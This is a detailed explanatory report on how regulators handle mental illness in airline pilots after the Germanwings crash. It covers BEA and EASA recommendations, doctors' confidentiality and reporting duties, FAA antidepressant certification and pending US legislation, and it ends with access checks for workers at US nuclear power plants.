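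BEA compared airlines with two French employers. EDF, which runs France's nuclear power stations, moves an employee who becomes unfit to another post on the same salary, and its doctors told the investigators that staff therefore felt free to report illness. The state railway SNCF offers an unfit driver another job, possibly at lower pay, and said that its drivers were rather worried by their medical assessments. Both accounts suggest that protecting pay makes staff more willing to report illness, but they are the impressions of company doctors and managers, and nobody measured how often staff in either company hid an illness.

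### When a German doctor may speak

Section 203 of the German criminal code makes it an offence for a doctor to disclose a patient's secret unlawfully, punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. The doctor may pass the information on if the patient consents. Without consent, the doctor has to rely mainly on section 34, a general defence for acts done to avert an imminent danger to life or another legal interest. There must be no other way to avert the danger, the interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger.

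Physician C suspected a psychosis on 10 March. It was unclear whether the danger was imminent, given that the patient was about to get a 19-day sick note, or whether persuading him to enter hospital might have averted it. Nobody had told doctors what counted as an imminent danger in the case of a pilot, and the LBA wasn't set up to receive named medical information. Doctors risked prosecution and the loss of their right to practise if they disclosed information wrongly, but broke no law if they wrongly stayed silent.

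A BEA survey found that doctors wait until a threat is unmistakable when they have no formal definition of "imminent danger" or "threat to public safety". The BEA concluded, as quoted in The Regulatory Review, that the co-pilot's own doctors probably thought breaking confidentiality was riskier than keeping it, particularly for themselves.

### Should doctors have to report a pilot?

Canada's Aeronautics Act requires a doctor who has reasonable grounds to believe that a patient is a pilot to tell a medical adviser at the transport ministry, without delay, about any condition likely to be a hazard to aviation safety. Pilots must tell any doctor who examines them that they hold a licence, and holding one counts as consent to the report. The Act protects a doctor who reports in good faith from legal and disciplinary proceedings, and no court may use the report as evidence.

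A Canadian doctor therefore has far less to decide than a German one, because the danger need not be imminent and the Act specifies whom to call. If Germany had had such a law, physician C would almost certainly have reported the suspected psychosis two weeks before the crash.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, permits but does not require them to disclose patient information without consent if withholding it may expose others to death or serious harm. Doctors are told to seek the patient's consent first where practicable. Those who persistently ignore this guidance risk losing their registration, so the permission comes close to a duty. Doctors mostly use it to report drivers.

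After the crash, the BEA, France's air accident investigator, wanted European rules to move towards requiring doctors to report certain illnesses in pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, commended the BEA for pressing regulators on this. Pilots' unions were split. Yves Deshayes, vice-president of the largest French pilots' union, told Carrier Management that some pilots would not seek treatment if seeing a doctor could cost them their job. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit called the recommendations balanced but wanted strict data protection and criteria for which illnesses doctors must report.

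Deshayes's fear is plausible. In the 1990s, three-quarters of the depressed pilots who called a US advice service said they meant to keep flying, either untreated or on medication they would hide. They had been frank with a doctor, however, and meant to deceive only the aviation authority. A duty to report would give such pilots a reason to deceive the doctor as well. The co-pilot may have been as open with his doctors as he was because he trusted them to keep quiet. Under a law like Canada's, he might have hidden from them that he was a pilot.

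The available counts don't show whether compulsory reporting by doctors exposes more sick pilots or drives them into hiding. Norway, which obliges doctors to notify the authorities when a pilot's condition is likely to last, finds about 60 applicants unfit for every 3,000 class 1 certificates, or 2%. France and Spain, which have no such duty for pilots, find about 2.2% and 1.7%. A large effect in either direction might make Norway stand out, but these rough national totals cover every kind of illness and omit pilots who stay away from doctors.

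The effect of a reporting duty probably depends on how narrow it is. Most depressed pilots are no danger to their passengers, and a law that required doctors to report all of them would deter many from seeking treatment while identifying almost no dangerous pilots. Suspected psychosis in a pilot who is still on the roster is rare, so a duty limited to such cases would give most patients nothing to fear. The BEA's summary, *Organisation of the Safety Investigation*, recommends a similar requirement to report when a patient's health is "very likely to impact public safety", with protection against unnecessary disclosure.

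### How safe a pilot's mind has to be

Aviation doctors have a numerical limit for acceptable medical risk, the 1% rule. It comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, and its derivation shows why it fails for a suicidal pilot.

1. The starting point is an acceptable accident risk of one in 10 million flying hours.
2. At most a tenth of that risk may come from the failure of one system, such as the pilot, and at most a tenth of that tenth from medical incapacity. That leaves one accident in a billion hours.
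3. Incapacity is assumed to matter only in the critical phases of a flight, which make up at most a tenth of it. A pilot may therefore become incapacitated once in 100 million hours.
4. The other pilot fails to take over at most one time in a hundred, which raises the tolerable rate to once in a million hours.
5. A year has 8,760 hours, or about 10,000. One in a million per hour is therefore about one in a hundred per year.

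A pilot with a heart condition may fly, on this reasoning, if the chance of collapse within the year is no more than 1%. The fourth step supposes a colleague who is in the cockpit and able to take control. A pilot who means to crash can wait until that colleague has gone to the toilet, so BEA removed the step and arrived at a limit of 0.01% a year or lower. (The third step looks doubtful too, since the co-pilot acted in cruise. Without it the limit would be 0.001%.)

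The average pilot's risk is already far below the 0.01% limit, given how few pilots have ever crashed deliberately. The limit matters for pilots with a higher risk, such as those who have had severe depression, but nobody has the data to tell which of them meet it. The BEA conceded that closer psychiatric follow-up might still not bring these pilots within the limit.

### The eleven recommendations

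The psychiatrists and aviation doctors whom BEA consulted mostly opposed testing every pilot in depth for serious mental illness. Sudden psychosis is rare and unpredictable, a recurring disorder may show no signs between episodes, and a patient can pretend to be well. Mass testing would also ground healthy pilots while they waited for unnecessary checks. BEA accepted this and instead asked EASA to require examiners to define how they will follow up any pilot with a psychiatric history when they issue the certificate. Follow-up might mean a certificate valid for a shorter period or a psychiatric evaluation at each renewal, neither of which the co-pilot's waiver had required.

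In two more recommendations, BEA asked EASA and European governments to collect and analyse cases of pilots who become incapacitated in flight, because there was almost no data on mental illness in the cockpit. BEA summarises the remaining eight as dealing with doctors' reporting duties, antidepressants, the consequences of losing a licence, and peer support.

The aim was to define when a pilot may fly while taking antidepressants. Britain already allowed three common ones, provided the pilot had been fully recovered for at least four weeks, passed a medical flight test, flew only alongside another pilot and attended follow-up every three months at first. European rules also allowed for this, but no French examiner had ever certified a pilot who declared taking antidepressants.

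The main evidence on the safety of antidepressants in pilots came from Australia, which has permitted them since 1987. A ten-year study there matched 481 certificate holders who had antidepressant prescriptions with a comparison group. Those with prescriptions had 18 accidents and 113 incidents, while the comparison group had 15 accidents and 131 incidents. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few accidents the study could have missed a moderate increase in risk. It also covered only people whose prescriptions the authority knew about. If antidepressants were not permitted, many depressed pilots would probably fly untreated or take the drugs in secret.

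BEA asked EASA and the airlines' association IATA to get airlines to reduce what pilots lose when they lose their licence, for instance through wider insurance or a worthwhile job on the ground. Deshayes told Carrier Management that insurance would not make pilots disclose, because it would replace a few years' salary and not a career. He has a point about a 27-year-old. But for a pilot who needs six months off to recover, the decision to disclose may depend on having an income during those months, which insurance like the co-pilot's would not provide because it paid only for permanent unfitness.

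BEA warned that adopting only some of its proposals could be counterproductive. Introducing a duty to report without income protection or a route back to flying would only give pilots more to lose by seeing a doctor.

### Two people in the cockpit

The quickest response came three days after the crash, when EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. This usually meant that a flight attendant came in when one pilot went to the toilet.

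The attendant could open the door from inside if the remaining pilot collapsed or refused to open it. Having another person there might also interrupt a suicide, because suicidal people often think in a narrowed, all-or-nothing way, which company can sometimes break. But the rule could never be a complete defence, since the other pilot was in the cockpit during the Japan Airlines crash of 1982 and the Royal Air Maroc crash of 1994 and could not prevent either. The rule also gave more people access to the controls, which security officials had spent over a decade trying to restrict.

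A task force led by EASA advised in July 2015 that airlines should keep requiring at least two people in the cockpit and evaluate the rule after a year. Airlines in many countries had followed it before the crash without reporting problems. A German government task force reported that the rule increased safety, while pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing it. EASA relaxed its advice in 2016 and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

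BEA also considered redesigning the cockpit door, with fingerprint access or a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit. It made no recommendation because each design either weakened the protection against hijackers or cost money for little security benefit. It also judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater danger.

### What became law

The EASA task force had also proposed psychological evaluation before a pilot enters airline service, random drug and alcohol tests, closer supervision of aeromedical examiners, a European database of medical certificates, and support programmes for pilots. Much of this became binding through Regulation (EU) 2018/1042, which the European Commission adopted in July 2018. It applied from February 2021, six months later than planned because of the pandemic.

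The regulation requires airlines to make sure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they start flying passengers. This one-time assessment considers whether a person suits the work and is not meant to look for mental illness. The co-pilot would very likely have passed it. Lufthansa had accepted him in 2008 as one of 384 trainees from 6,530 applicants, after tests of reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality traits, and his first known depression began a few months later.

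The regulation also has inspectors test crew members for alcohol during checks on parked aircraft, and it requires airlines to have procedures for preventing and detecting drug and alcohol misuse. Such tests address a more common danger than suicide, but they would not have stopped the co-pilot. Toxicologists found two antidepressants and a sleeping drug in his remains.

The provision most relevant to the co-pilot's case requires every airline to give its pilots access to a support programme they can use without being punished. The regulation does not require treating doctors to report pilots or airlines to insure pilots against losing their licence, although EASA's guidance suggests that airlines might offer better cover and alternative jobs. European law adopted peer support but left the harder questions of confidentiality and income largely to national governments and employers, which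 is close to the piecemeal adoption that BEA had warned against.

The rules for medical certificates changed separately. Since 2019, the first class 1 examination has had to include a comprehensive mental health assessment and a drug and alcohol screen. EASA also set up the database of certificates, which makes it harder to hide a refusal in one country from an examiner in another. The database holds no notes from private physicians, so it would not have revealed what happened in February and March 2015. MESAFE, a later EASA research project that ended in 2024, studied how to diagnose and treat mental illness early in pilots and air traffic controllers and how the medical rules might change in response.

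### What happens when a pilot calls

In a peer support programme, trained colleagues confidentially help operators with personal problems. Programmes differ, but BEA's descriptions of existing ones and EASA's guidance on the 2018 regulation show roughly how a call proceeds.

Pilots call a number that their airline or union has publicised. At the US airline Delta, a commercial answering service takes calls around the clock and passes them to volunteers. Relatives, colleagues and managers can also refer a pilot to Project Wingman, which the pilots' union at American Airlines runs with the company's employee assistance programme.

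A volunteer who is also a pilot then talks to the caller but does not make a diagnosis. As pilots, the volunteers understand how much a medical certificate matters to the caller, and callers may admit things to a fellow pilot that they would not tell an examiner. Some callers only need to talk about a divorce or a frightening flight. Mental health professionals train the volunteers and advise them on difficult cases.

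If the caller needs treatment, the volunteer helps to arrange it. An employee assistance programme at a US airline may find a nearby therapist during the call and phone later to check that the appointment took place. If the caller is unfit to fly, European rules already forbid flying, and the volunteer tries to persuade the caller to report sick and see an aeromedical examiner. EASA's guidance provides for temporary relief from flying and support during the return to work. Only the examiner or the aviation authority can restore a medical certificate.

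Throughout this the airline should learn no names. The guidance lets the programme give it only anonymous totals, for managing safety.

Confidentiality ends when there is a serious safety concern. Suppose a caller describes hearing voices, intends to fly in the morning and refuses to call in sick. Under the guidance, the airline and the programme should already have agreed what happens next, and clearly defined cases can be referred to an aeromedical examiner. If the agreement mentions only "serious" concerns, the volunteer taking the call faces much the same uncertainty as the German physicians did, with less medical training. And if pilots don't know when confidentiality ends, the most troubled of them are likely to assume that anything they say will reach the airline.

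### Whether peer support works

Germanwings pilots already had access to a confidential support service in 2015. The Mayday Foundation, which has helped the crews of German airlines since 1994, had a hotline and about 300 volunteers, and helped 300 to 400 pilots a year. It had concentrated on stress after critical incidents, such as in-flight emergencies. BEA found no record that the co-pilot ever called the foundation, and could not establish whether he distrusted it, did not know how it worked or feared losing his licence.

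Project Wingman received three to five calls a day, or between 1,100 and 1,800 a year, about problems ranging from excessive sick leave to mental illness. This is the number of calls, not the number of callers. Such figures show that pilots will use a service run by other pilots, but not how many callers were unfit to fly, how many stopped flying as a result, or how many equally ill colleagues never called.

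BEA tried to collect precise data on the use and effectiveness of peer support programmes but could not, partly because programmes that promise confidentiality keep few written records. The 2018 regulation also applies to small airlines, where BEA expected peer support to be harder to establish because jobs are less secure and a pilot might know every volunteer personally.

Deliberate crashes are too rare to show whether support programmes prevent them, but an effect on ordinary illness would be easier to detect. Without naming anyone, programmes could record how many callers grounded themselves, how long those pilots had been ill before they called and how many flew again. Anonymous surveys at airlines that introduced a programme at different times could show whether fewer pilots hide their symptoms afterwards.

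## American pilots and the cost of disclosing mental illness

An airline pilot in the United States who starts taking an antidepressant must stop flying immediately and may have to wait more than a year to fly again. Before 2010, pilots could not fly while taking these drugs. That year, according to Aviation Week's *Point of Law*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began considering pilots with mild to moderate depression for clearance to fly if they took one of four specific antidepressants. The agency has relaxed its terms several times since, most of all between December 2025 and November 2026, hoping that pilots who expect fair treatment will stop hiding their illness.

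### One captain's year on the ground

Suppose a 35-year-old airline captain becomes depressed, and on 1 December 2026 her family doctor prescribes sertraline (Zoloft), one of the original four drugs. Her case is an easy one because she has never been psychotic or suicidal and takes no other psychiatric medicine.

The pilot is grounded as soon as she takes her first dose, and again whenever the dose changes, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). She then has to take the same dose of the same drug for three months before she can complete the tests that the FAA requires. The wait was twelve months in 2010 and later six, and the FAA cut it to three on 3 December 2025, according to its *Guide for Aviation Examiners Archives and Updates* (2025). If her doctor raises her dose in week ten, the three months start again.

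On the FAA's medical application form, pilots must state what medication they take, which health professionals they have seen in the past three years, and whether they have "ever in [their] life" had any of a long list of conditions, including depression. A 50-year-old pilot must therefore declare an episode of depression at 19. The rules on counselling are less clear. Under the examiners' guide, pilots should list it only if it relates to a psychiatric condition or substance abuse, but the FAA's *Mental Health & Aviation Medical Clearances Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024) found that the agency's various instructions contradict each other. In May 2026 the FAA published new advice that encourages therapy "when medically appropriate", but as Ryan points out in *FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide*, it did not change the certification rules.

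An ordinary aviation medical examiner (AME) can issue a certificate on the spot for some mild conditions, but must defer the case of a pilot on a psychiatric drug to the FAA for a decision. For antidepressants, the FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* says, "The AME may not issue."

The captain needs a special issuance, a certificate that the FAA grants case by case to pilots who don't meet the standard rules. She has to find an examiner with extra training under HIMS, a programme that began with alcoholic pilots. The FAA's *HIMS AME Checklist SSRI Initial Certification* requires her signed statement, all her treatment records, an in-person examination and confirmation of the three months on one dose. She also needs a psychiatrist's report and a set of cognitive tests by a specially trained neuropsychologist. Pilots often wait months for these tests. The FAA was the only aviation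 authority of those the FAA committee compared that required them for every pilot on an antidepressant.

Her file then goes to Oklahoma City and on to an FAA psychiatrist in Washington. The committee found that the psychiatrist's review alone took 150 to 180 days, against a target of 30, and that the whole process took more than 500 days when the wait was six months. If the wait is three months shorter and nothing else has become faster, the process would take about 410 days, and the captain would fly again in mid-January 2028. The Dutch aviation news site Up in the Sky reports that the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, also says the process can take more than a year.

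Staying certified has become much easier than getting certified:

| | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable dose before a first application | 6 months | 3 months |
| Cognitive tests for a first application | Required | Required |
| Renewal | FAA decides | An examiner can decide for pilots the FAA has accepted |
| Chief pilot's reports | Every 3 months | Usually none |
| Wait after a dose change, once authorised | 6 months | 30 days |

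The change to renewals took effect on 29 July 2026. *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an examiner must still defer if the pilot has new psychiatric symptoms, a worsening condition or a new substance use disorder, or if the examiner or the treating doctor has other concerns. The chief pilot's reports have also ended, so the captain's manager no longer needs to know about her depression or write to the FAA about how she is coping with it, though the airline will notice that she is off sick.

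The 30-day rule comes from guidance the FAA updated on 18 November 2026. *Up in the Sky* says the rule applies to pilots who already have authorisation and requires 30 days of documented stability on the new dose. It also says the update cut the wait after stopping an antidepressant from 90 days to 60, though an earlier edition of the FAA guide already gives 60. A pilot who stops also faces another deferral.

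The committee had noticed that many applicants stopped taking drugs the FAA permits because they believed they would get through the process faster without them, an impression the agency's own leaflets encouraged. A pilot in late 2026 could still reasonably draw that conclusion, since the wait is 60 days after stopping a drug but three months for those who stay on it, who must also take cognitive tests. A pilot who stops for this reason may well become depressed again.

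### What it costs, and what lying costs

Insurance often doesn't cover the FAA's tests, and pilots may have to fly to see the specialists, but they usually lose much more in pay. If the captain earns $180,000, has 60 days of sick leave and then receives disability insurance at half pay, 410 days on the ground cost her about $86,000. (The salary and insurance are hypothetical, and many policies limit what they pay for mental illness.) A student pilot has no sick leave and may be paying interest on a training loan while grounded.

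Pilots who hide a mental illness face penalties only if someone finds out. A false statement on the medical form is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and the FAA can revoke a pilot's licence as well as the medical certificate. The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that the authorities were investigating nearly 5,000 pilots who received veterans' disability benefits and might not have told the FAA about the condition that qualified them. Some received the benefits for mental illness. The authorities had identified the pilots by comparing two government databases, and the FAA ordered about 60 of them to stop flying while it reviewed their records. Treatment by a private therapist whom the pilot pays in cash would not appear in those databases.

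### How many pilots hide illness

*Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (2016), by Wu, Donnelly-McLay, Weisskopf and colleagues, reports the best-known survey of depression among pilots, conducted after the Germanwings crash. The researchers recruited pilots in many countries through airlines, unions and social media to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire. Of the 3,485 who took part, 1,837 (53%) finished. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many pilots saw the invitation. Among the 1,848 who answered the questions on depression, 233 (12.6%) scored above the usual threshold for depression, and 75 (4.1%) had recently thought of harming themselves or that they would be better off dead.

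The 12.6% is the share of pilots flagged by a short questionnaire, the PHQ-9, not the share who are depressed. In a large pooled analysis of studies that checked the PHQ-9 against clinical interviews, the questionnaire also flagged about 15% of people without major depression. At that rate, it would flag more than 12.6% of a group with no depressed pilots. The false alarm rate is presumably lower among working pilots than in those studies, many of which took place in clinics, but without knowing it nobody can convert the survey's figure into a number of ill pilots.

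*Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, by Hoffman, Aden, Barbera and colleagues (2022), is a later American survey of pilots' avoidance of care. It was also anonymous and open to whoever chose to answer. Of 3,765 pilots, 56.1% said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their certificate. Informal medical advice, for instance from a friend who is a doctor, had been sought by 45.7%, and 26.8% had withheld or misrepresented something on a written health questionnaire. The questions covered every kind of illness, so the figures do not separate mental illness from physical complaints such as back pain.

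Anonymity is a strength of the survey, since few people would put their name to an admission that could end in prosecution. Many respondents gave the certificate as their reason for avoiding care, and about a thousand said they had withheld or misrepresented health information. The survey can't establish that a quarter of all pilots have done so, because pilots with a grievance against the FAA had more reason to respond, while those most afraid of exposure, or too ill to bother, had less. Nobody can say which effect was larger. The FAA committee nevertheless cited this group's work as showing that the duty to disclose therapy "indisputably" drives pilots away from care. The large number of pilots who say it does is good evidence about their fears, but no survey of this kind measured how many would behave differently under another rule.

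Laboratory tests on pilots who died in crashes provide evidence that doesn't depend on volunteers. Sen, Akin, Canfield and Chaturvedi (2007) looked up the medical histories of 61 such pilots who had a common type of antidepressant in their bodies, at a time when the FAA did not allow it. The agency had medical records for 59 of them. Only seven had ever declared a psychological condition, and three of those had declared the drug. The other 52 had declared neither a condition nor the drug. These were mostly private pilots, and a sample of people who died in accidents cannot show how common concealment was among those who landed safely. But the tests do confirm that some pilots secretly flew on the drugs under a flat ban.

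### Horizon Air Flight 2059

On 22 October 2023 Joseph Emerson, an off-duty captain with Alaska Airlines, was riding in the cockpit's spare seat on a Horizon Air flight from Everett, near Seattle, to San Francisco. He told the pilots he was not okay and reached up to pull the two red handles that shut off fuel to the engines in a fire. The pilots grabbed his hands and pushed the handles back before the engines lost power. Emerson left the cockpit, asked the cabin crew to restrain him, and at one point reached for the handle of an emergency exit. The plane landed safely in Portland.

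Emerson had taken psilocybin mushrooms about two days before the flight, at a gathering in memory of a dead friend, and had barely slept since. He said he had believed he was dreaming and was trying to wake up. He also told the police he had been depressed for about six months. The people responsible for certifying him knew none of this. Alaska Airlines said the FAA had never denied, suspended or revoked his medical certificate. In interviews, Emerson said he had been reluctant to take antidepressants because they would have stopped him flying. The rules in October 2023 would indeed have grounded him for six months on a stable dose, and then for as long as the FAA took to decide his case.

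Prosecutors first charged him with 83 counts of attempted murder, one for each other person on board. An Oregon grand jury rejected those charges and instead indicted him for endangering an aircraft and for 83 counts of reckless endangerment. In September 2025 he pleaded no contest to the state charges and guilty to a federal charge of interfering with a flight crew. The state court sentenced him to 50 days in jail, with credit for time served, five years' probation, 664 hours of community service and about $60,000 in restitution. Federal prosecutors sought a year in prison, but in November 2025 the federal judge sentenced him to the 46 days he had already spent in jail and three years of supervised release.

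Reformers often cite the case, and it fits their argument in one respect, because a man who thought he might need treatment avoided it to protect his job. No one knows whether sertraline would have kept him from taking mushrooms at a wake. During the incident, two colleagues within arm's reach stopped him.

### The 2024 committee

The FAA set up its committee on mental health six weeks later, on 4 December 2023. An official audit that July had found that the FAA's procedures for assessing pilots were thorough, but that pilots' reluctance to disclose mental illness limited the procedures' effectiveness. The committee included FAA doctors, unions, industry associations, academics and foreign regulators, and delivered 24 recommendations on 1 April 2024.

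Two of the committee's figures are widely cited. About 20% of pilots and controllers who report a mental health diagnosis are disqualified at first and cannot work until they resolve the matter. The FAA ultimately denies a certificate to only about 0.1% of applicants who disclose a health issue and complete the process. The committee offered the second figure to correct the belief that disclosure ends careers, and the FAA repeats it in its advice to pilots.

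The 0.1% figure is less reassuring than it seems. It covers applicants with any health issue, so the many with mild physical complaints lower it, and it excludes everyone who gave up after running out of money or patience. Up in the Sky presents it as the share of people with a mental health diagnosis who are finally found unfit, but the committee did not give that number, which is the one a depressed pilot would want. Even a pilot who expects to win in the end may be unable to afford a 410-day wait.

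The recommendations that bear most directly on the captain's case were these:

- Pilots should not have to declare talking therapy at all. The examiner should ask about stress at work and at home instead.
- Pilots who had hidden a condition should have at least two years in which to admit it without losing their certificate automatically or facing prosecution. The FAA can't grant immunity from the criminal law, but it can agree not to refer cases.
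- The wait on a stable dose should fall to two months for uncomplicated depression or anxiety, and the examiner should then be able to issue the certificate, with the FAA reviewing it afterwards.
- Neuropsychologists should test only pilots who show some clinical reason for it.
- Pilots who see a mental health professional through a peer support programme should not have to report it while they remain in the programme.

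The committee chose two months because antidepressants generally need four to six weeks to reach their full effect and carry an official warning about suicidal thoughts at the start of treatment, particularly in young patients. By early 2024, Australia and New Zealand required at least two to four weeks, Britain one month for most of the drugs, and Canada four months. The European minimum was four weeks, although the committee thought three months more realistic. Only Singapore matched the American requirement of six months.

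By late 2026 the FAA had partly followed the committee's proposals. It chose three months instead of two and gave examiners power over renewals but not first certificates. AVweb's *FAA Updates Antidepressant Protocol* credits the committee's influence for the changes of December 2025, when the FAA also added bupropion, vilazodone and several SNRIs to the list of permitted drugs. *New FAA Tool Helps Pilots Check Medication Restrictions* (Ryan, 2026) describes an online tool the FAA launched in October 2026 that lets pilots look up which medicines they can take and how long they must wait.

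### The Mental Health in Aviation Act

A bill in Congress would require the FAA to finish this work. The Senate version is named after John A. Hauser, a student pilot at the University of North Dakota who killed himself in an aircraft in October 2021. Senator Tammy Duckworth told the Miami Herald that the letters he left his parents described being trapped between wanting to get better and losing his licence to fly.

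The House passed its version of the *Mental Health in Aviation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 8 September 2025. It would give the FAA two years to rewrite its medical regulations to encourage people to seek help and to disclose. In that time the agency would also have to carry out the committee's recommendations "to the greatest extent practicable", or justify to Congress each one it rejects. The FAA would review special issuance every year. It would also have to set aside $13.74 million a year until 2028 for recruiting examiners and clearing the backlog, and $1.5 million a year for a campaign against stigma.

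The Senate unanimously passed its own amended bill on 24 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, reports that it shortens the deadline for new regulations to 18 months, authorises up to $15 million a year, and directs the FAA to consider letting specially trained examiners issue more certificates without sending them in for review. Like the House bill, it lets the FAA decline a recommendation if it explains why. The money may matter most because the agency has few psychiatrists. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator John Hoeven's *Mental Health in Aviation Act*, criticises its "very limited psychiatric staff", and the captain has to wait longer for a psychiatrist in Washington than she does on her dose.

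The Senate changed the text, so the House has to vote again before the bill can go to the president. The House had apparently not done so by late November 2026, when Up in the Sky still mentioned only the Senate's vote. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass a final version before its current term ends in January 2027.

### Do milder consequences make flying safer?

Supporters of reform argue that more pilots would disclose mental illness if the consequences were milder, and that a pilot in treatment is safer than one who hides an illness. The objection is that milder consequences would also return pilots with known illnesses to the cockpit sooner. Both effects are real, so whether reform improves safety depends on which is larger.

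In this hypothetical example, 1,000 pilots are depressed for a whole year. Under a strict rule that grounds pilots for the full year if they disclose, 100 disclose and 900 fly with a hidden illness. Under a milder rule that grounds them for three months, 200 disclose and 800 fly with a hidden illness. The 200 who disclose each fly for nine months, a total of 150 pilot-years. The milder rule therefore replaces 100 pilot-years of flying with hidden illness with 150 of flying with treated illness, so it improves safety only if a treated pilot is less than two-thirds as dangerous as one with a hidden illness. If 300 pilots disclosed under the milder rule, treated pilots would only need to be less than about nine-tenths as dangerous. If nobody new came forward, the milder rule would add 75 pilot-years of flying by people with depression.

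The main evidence on relative danger is still the Australian study that found no significant difference in accidents between certificate holders with antidepressant prescriptions and a matched group. A rough calculation from its counts gives a range from about 40% fewer accidents than the matched group to well over twice as many. The study made its comparison with pilots in general, but the reformers need only the weaker claim that treated pilots do better than depressed pilots who hide their illness. That is likely, because depression impairs concentration and treatment tends to improve it.

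The best evidence for the objection comes from the FAA's own files. The agency reviewed twelve years of antidepressant cases and found that cognitive test results had affected 20% of first certifications in some way. This does not show that the tests identified unsafe pilots, and the FAA committee said the question needed further study. But a test that affects one decision in five is hard to call a formality, and the committee proposed dropping it for most applicants before anyone had done that study. The evidence for dropping repeat tests was much stronger. They had made no difference to renewals when there were no clinical signs of a problem, and the FAA stopped requiring most of them in 2023.

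An increase in disclosure is less certain than the reformers suggest. In 2010 the FAA offered not to punish pilots who admitted that they had concealed antidepressants, and hardly any accepted. The committee blamed distrust. Another explanation is that the offer removed the punishment but left most of the deterrent, since a pilot who came forward still faced at least twelve months on a stable dose before the FAA would consider the case. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test. If the reformers are right, first applications from pilots on antidepressants should have risen since December 2025 by more than the longer list of drugs would explain. The FAA receives all these applications and could publish the count.

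The Human Intervention Motivation Study (HIMS), the programme for pilots with alcohol problems, is the precedent reformers like best. It started in the 1970s, when alcoholic pilots could expect to lose their careers and colleagues covered for them. Pilots who enter the programme go through treatment, usually residential, and then psychiatric and cognitive evaluation. If the FAA grants a special issuance, they return to work under years of supervision, with random alcohol tests, meetings, and regular reports from an examiner, a fellow pilot and a manager. Thousands have returned to flying through HIMS. Supporters commonly say that 85 to 90% of them stay sober, but when the National Academies reviewed the programme in 2023, they could not obtain the data to check its claims of success.

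Even if the figure is right, it supports only part of the case for treating pilots with depression more leniently. HIMS gives pilots a way back to flying, as the reformers want, but its supervision is strict, and pilots accept it because they would otherwise lose their careers. Supervision also works better for alcohol than for depression, because a blood test can reveal drinking over the previous few weeks whatever the pilot says, while an examiner checking whether depression has returned has to rely mostly on the pilot's own account.

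## American nuclear power stations: access checks and observation by colleagues

Everyone who works unescorted inside the fence of an American nuclear power station has a legal duty to report worrying behaviour by anyone else, whereas pilots control most of what an aviation doctor learns about their state of mind. The company that runs the plant decides who keeps that access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, issued its rule on access in 1991. It ordered plants to tighten their checks after the attacks of September 2001, according to the NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*, and last revised the rule substantially in 2009.

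### Getting inside the fence

An electrician hired by a contractor must pass the checks in the eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the government's online text of the rule, before entering a plant's protected or vital areas without an escort. The protected area is the fenced and guarded part of the site, and a vital area contains equipment that keeps the reactor safe. The checks also apply to guards, anyone who could affect the plant's safety by computer from elsewhere, and the officials who approve everyone else.

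The electrician first signs a consent form. He may withdraw his consent later, but that ends his application, and other plants can see that he withdrew.

The plant verifies the applicant's Social Security number and uses his fingerprints to obtain his FBI criminal record. It also checks his employment over the past three years. It questions every employer from the latest year and, for each month of the two years before that, the employer he worked for longest. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant records this and finds another source. It also evaluates his full credit history, partly for signs of fraud, and speaks to referees who are neither close relatives nor members of his household.

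An applicant for access also takes a drug and alcohol test and a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets a threshold in advance for each scale of the psychological test, and a clinician must interview any applicant whose score crosses one. Whatever their scores, clinicians also interview reactor operators, armed officers, security managers, administrators of the plant's computer networks, people who search for weapons and explosives, and people who can approve access.

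This is a sensible way to use a weak test, because crossing the threshold leads to an interview with a clinician, not straight to a refusal. But the clinician is looking for something very rare, so a positive finding has poor predictive value, and the rule sets no standard for how accurate the test or the interview must be. The whole process must give "high assurance" that the electrician is trustworthy and reliable. According to a footnote in the NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), the agency's commissioners treat "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance" when they decide how much regulation is appropriate.

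A reviewing official at the plant decides whether to grant access. The official may refuse access based on part of the file, but may grant it only after evaluating the whole file. The NRC's *Access Authorization* (2024), a procedure for inspecting plants that are under construction or about to restart, warns against applying "best effort" too broadly. A plant may accept a best effort to reach a single employer that doesn't respond, but it can't approve the applicant on the ground that its investigation as a whole was a best effort.

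A person denied access at one plant may not enter any plant, even with an escort, until they pass the full process for new applicants. The industry keeps a common database of people denied access since the start of 1997.

A worker who is refused access can ask for a review, but he has no access while it lasts. The plant must tell him the grounds for refusal, let him add information and provide an impartial, independent review by its own management. If he asks in writing, he also gets the information behind the decision, though the plant may remove the names of the people who supplied it. The review is a weak safeguard for someone shut out of a whole industry, because the rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to hear his case.

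### What the plant learns afterwards

If the plant grants the electrician access, it repeats his criminal and credit checks within five years. For the key staff who always have the interview, it repeats those checks within three years and the psychological assessment within five. An electrician outside that group who never leaves the industry for more than a year may take the psychological test only once in his career. If he becomes severely depressed in his fourth year, the plant will probably find out from him or a colleague, or after something has gone wrong.

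A nuclear plant worker's supervisor reviews him every year, and must interview him if the two don't see each other often enough for the supervisor to form a reasonable opinion. The worker must promptly report an arrest or any other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance. The reviewing official must evaluate the arrest or legal action on the day the report arrives.

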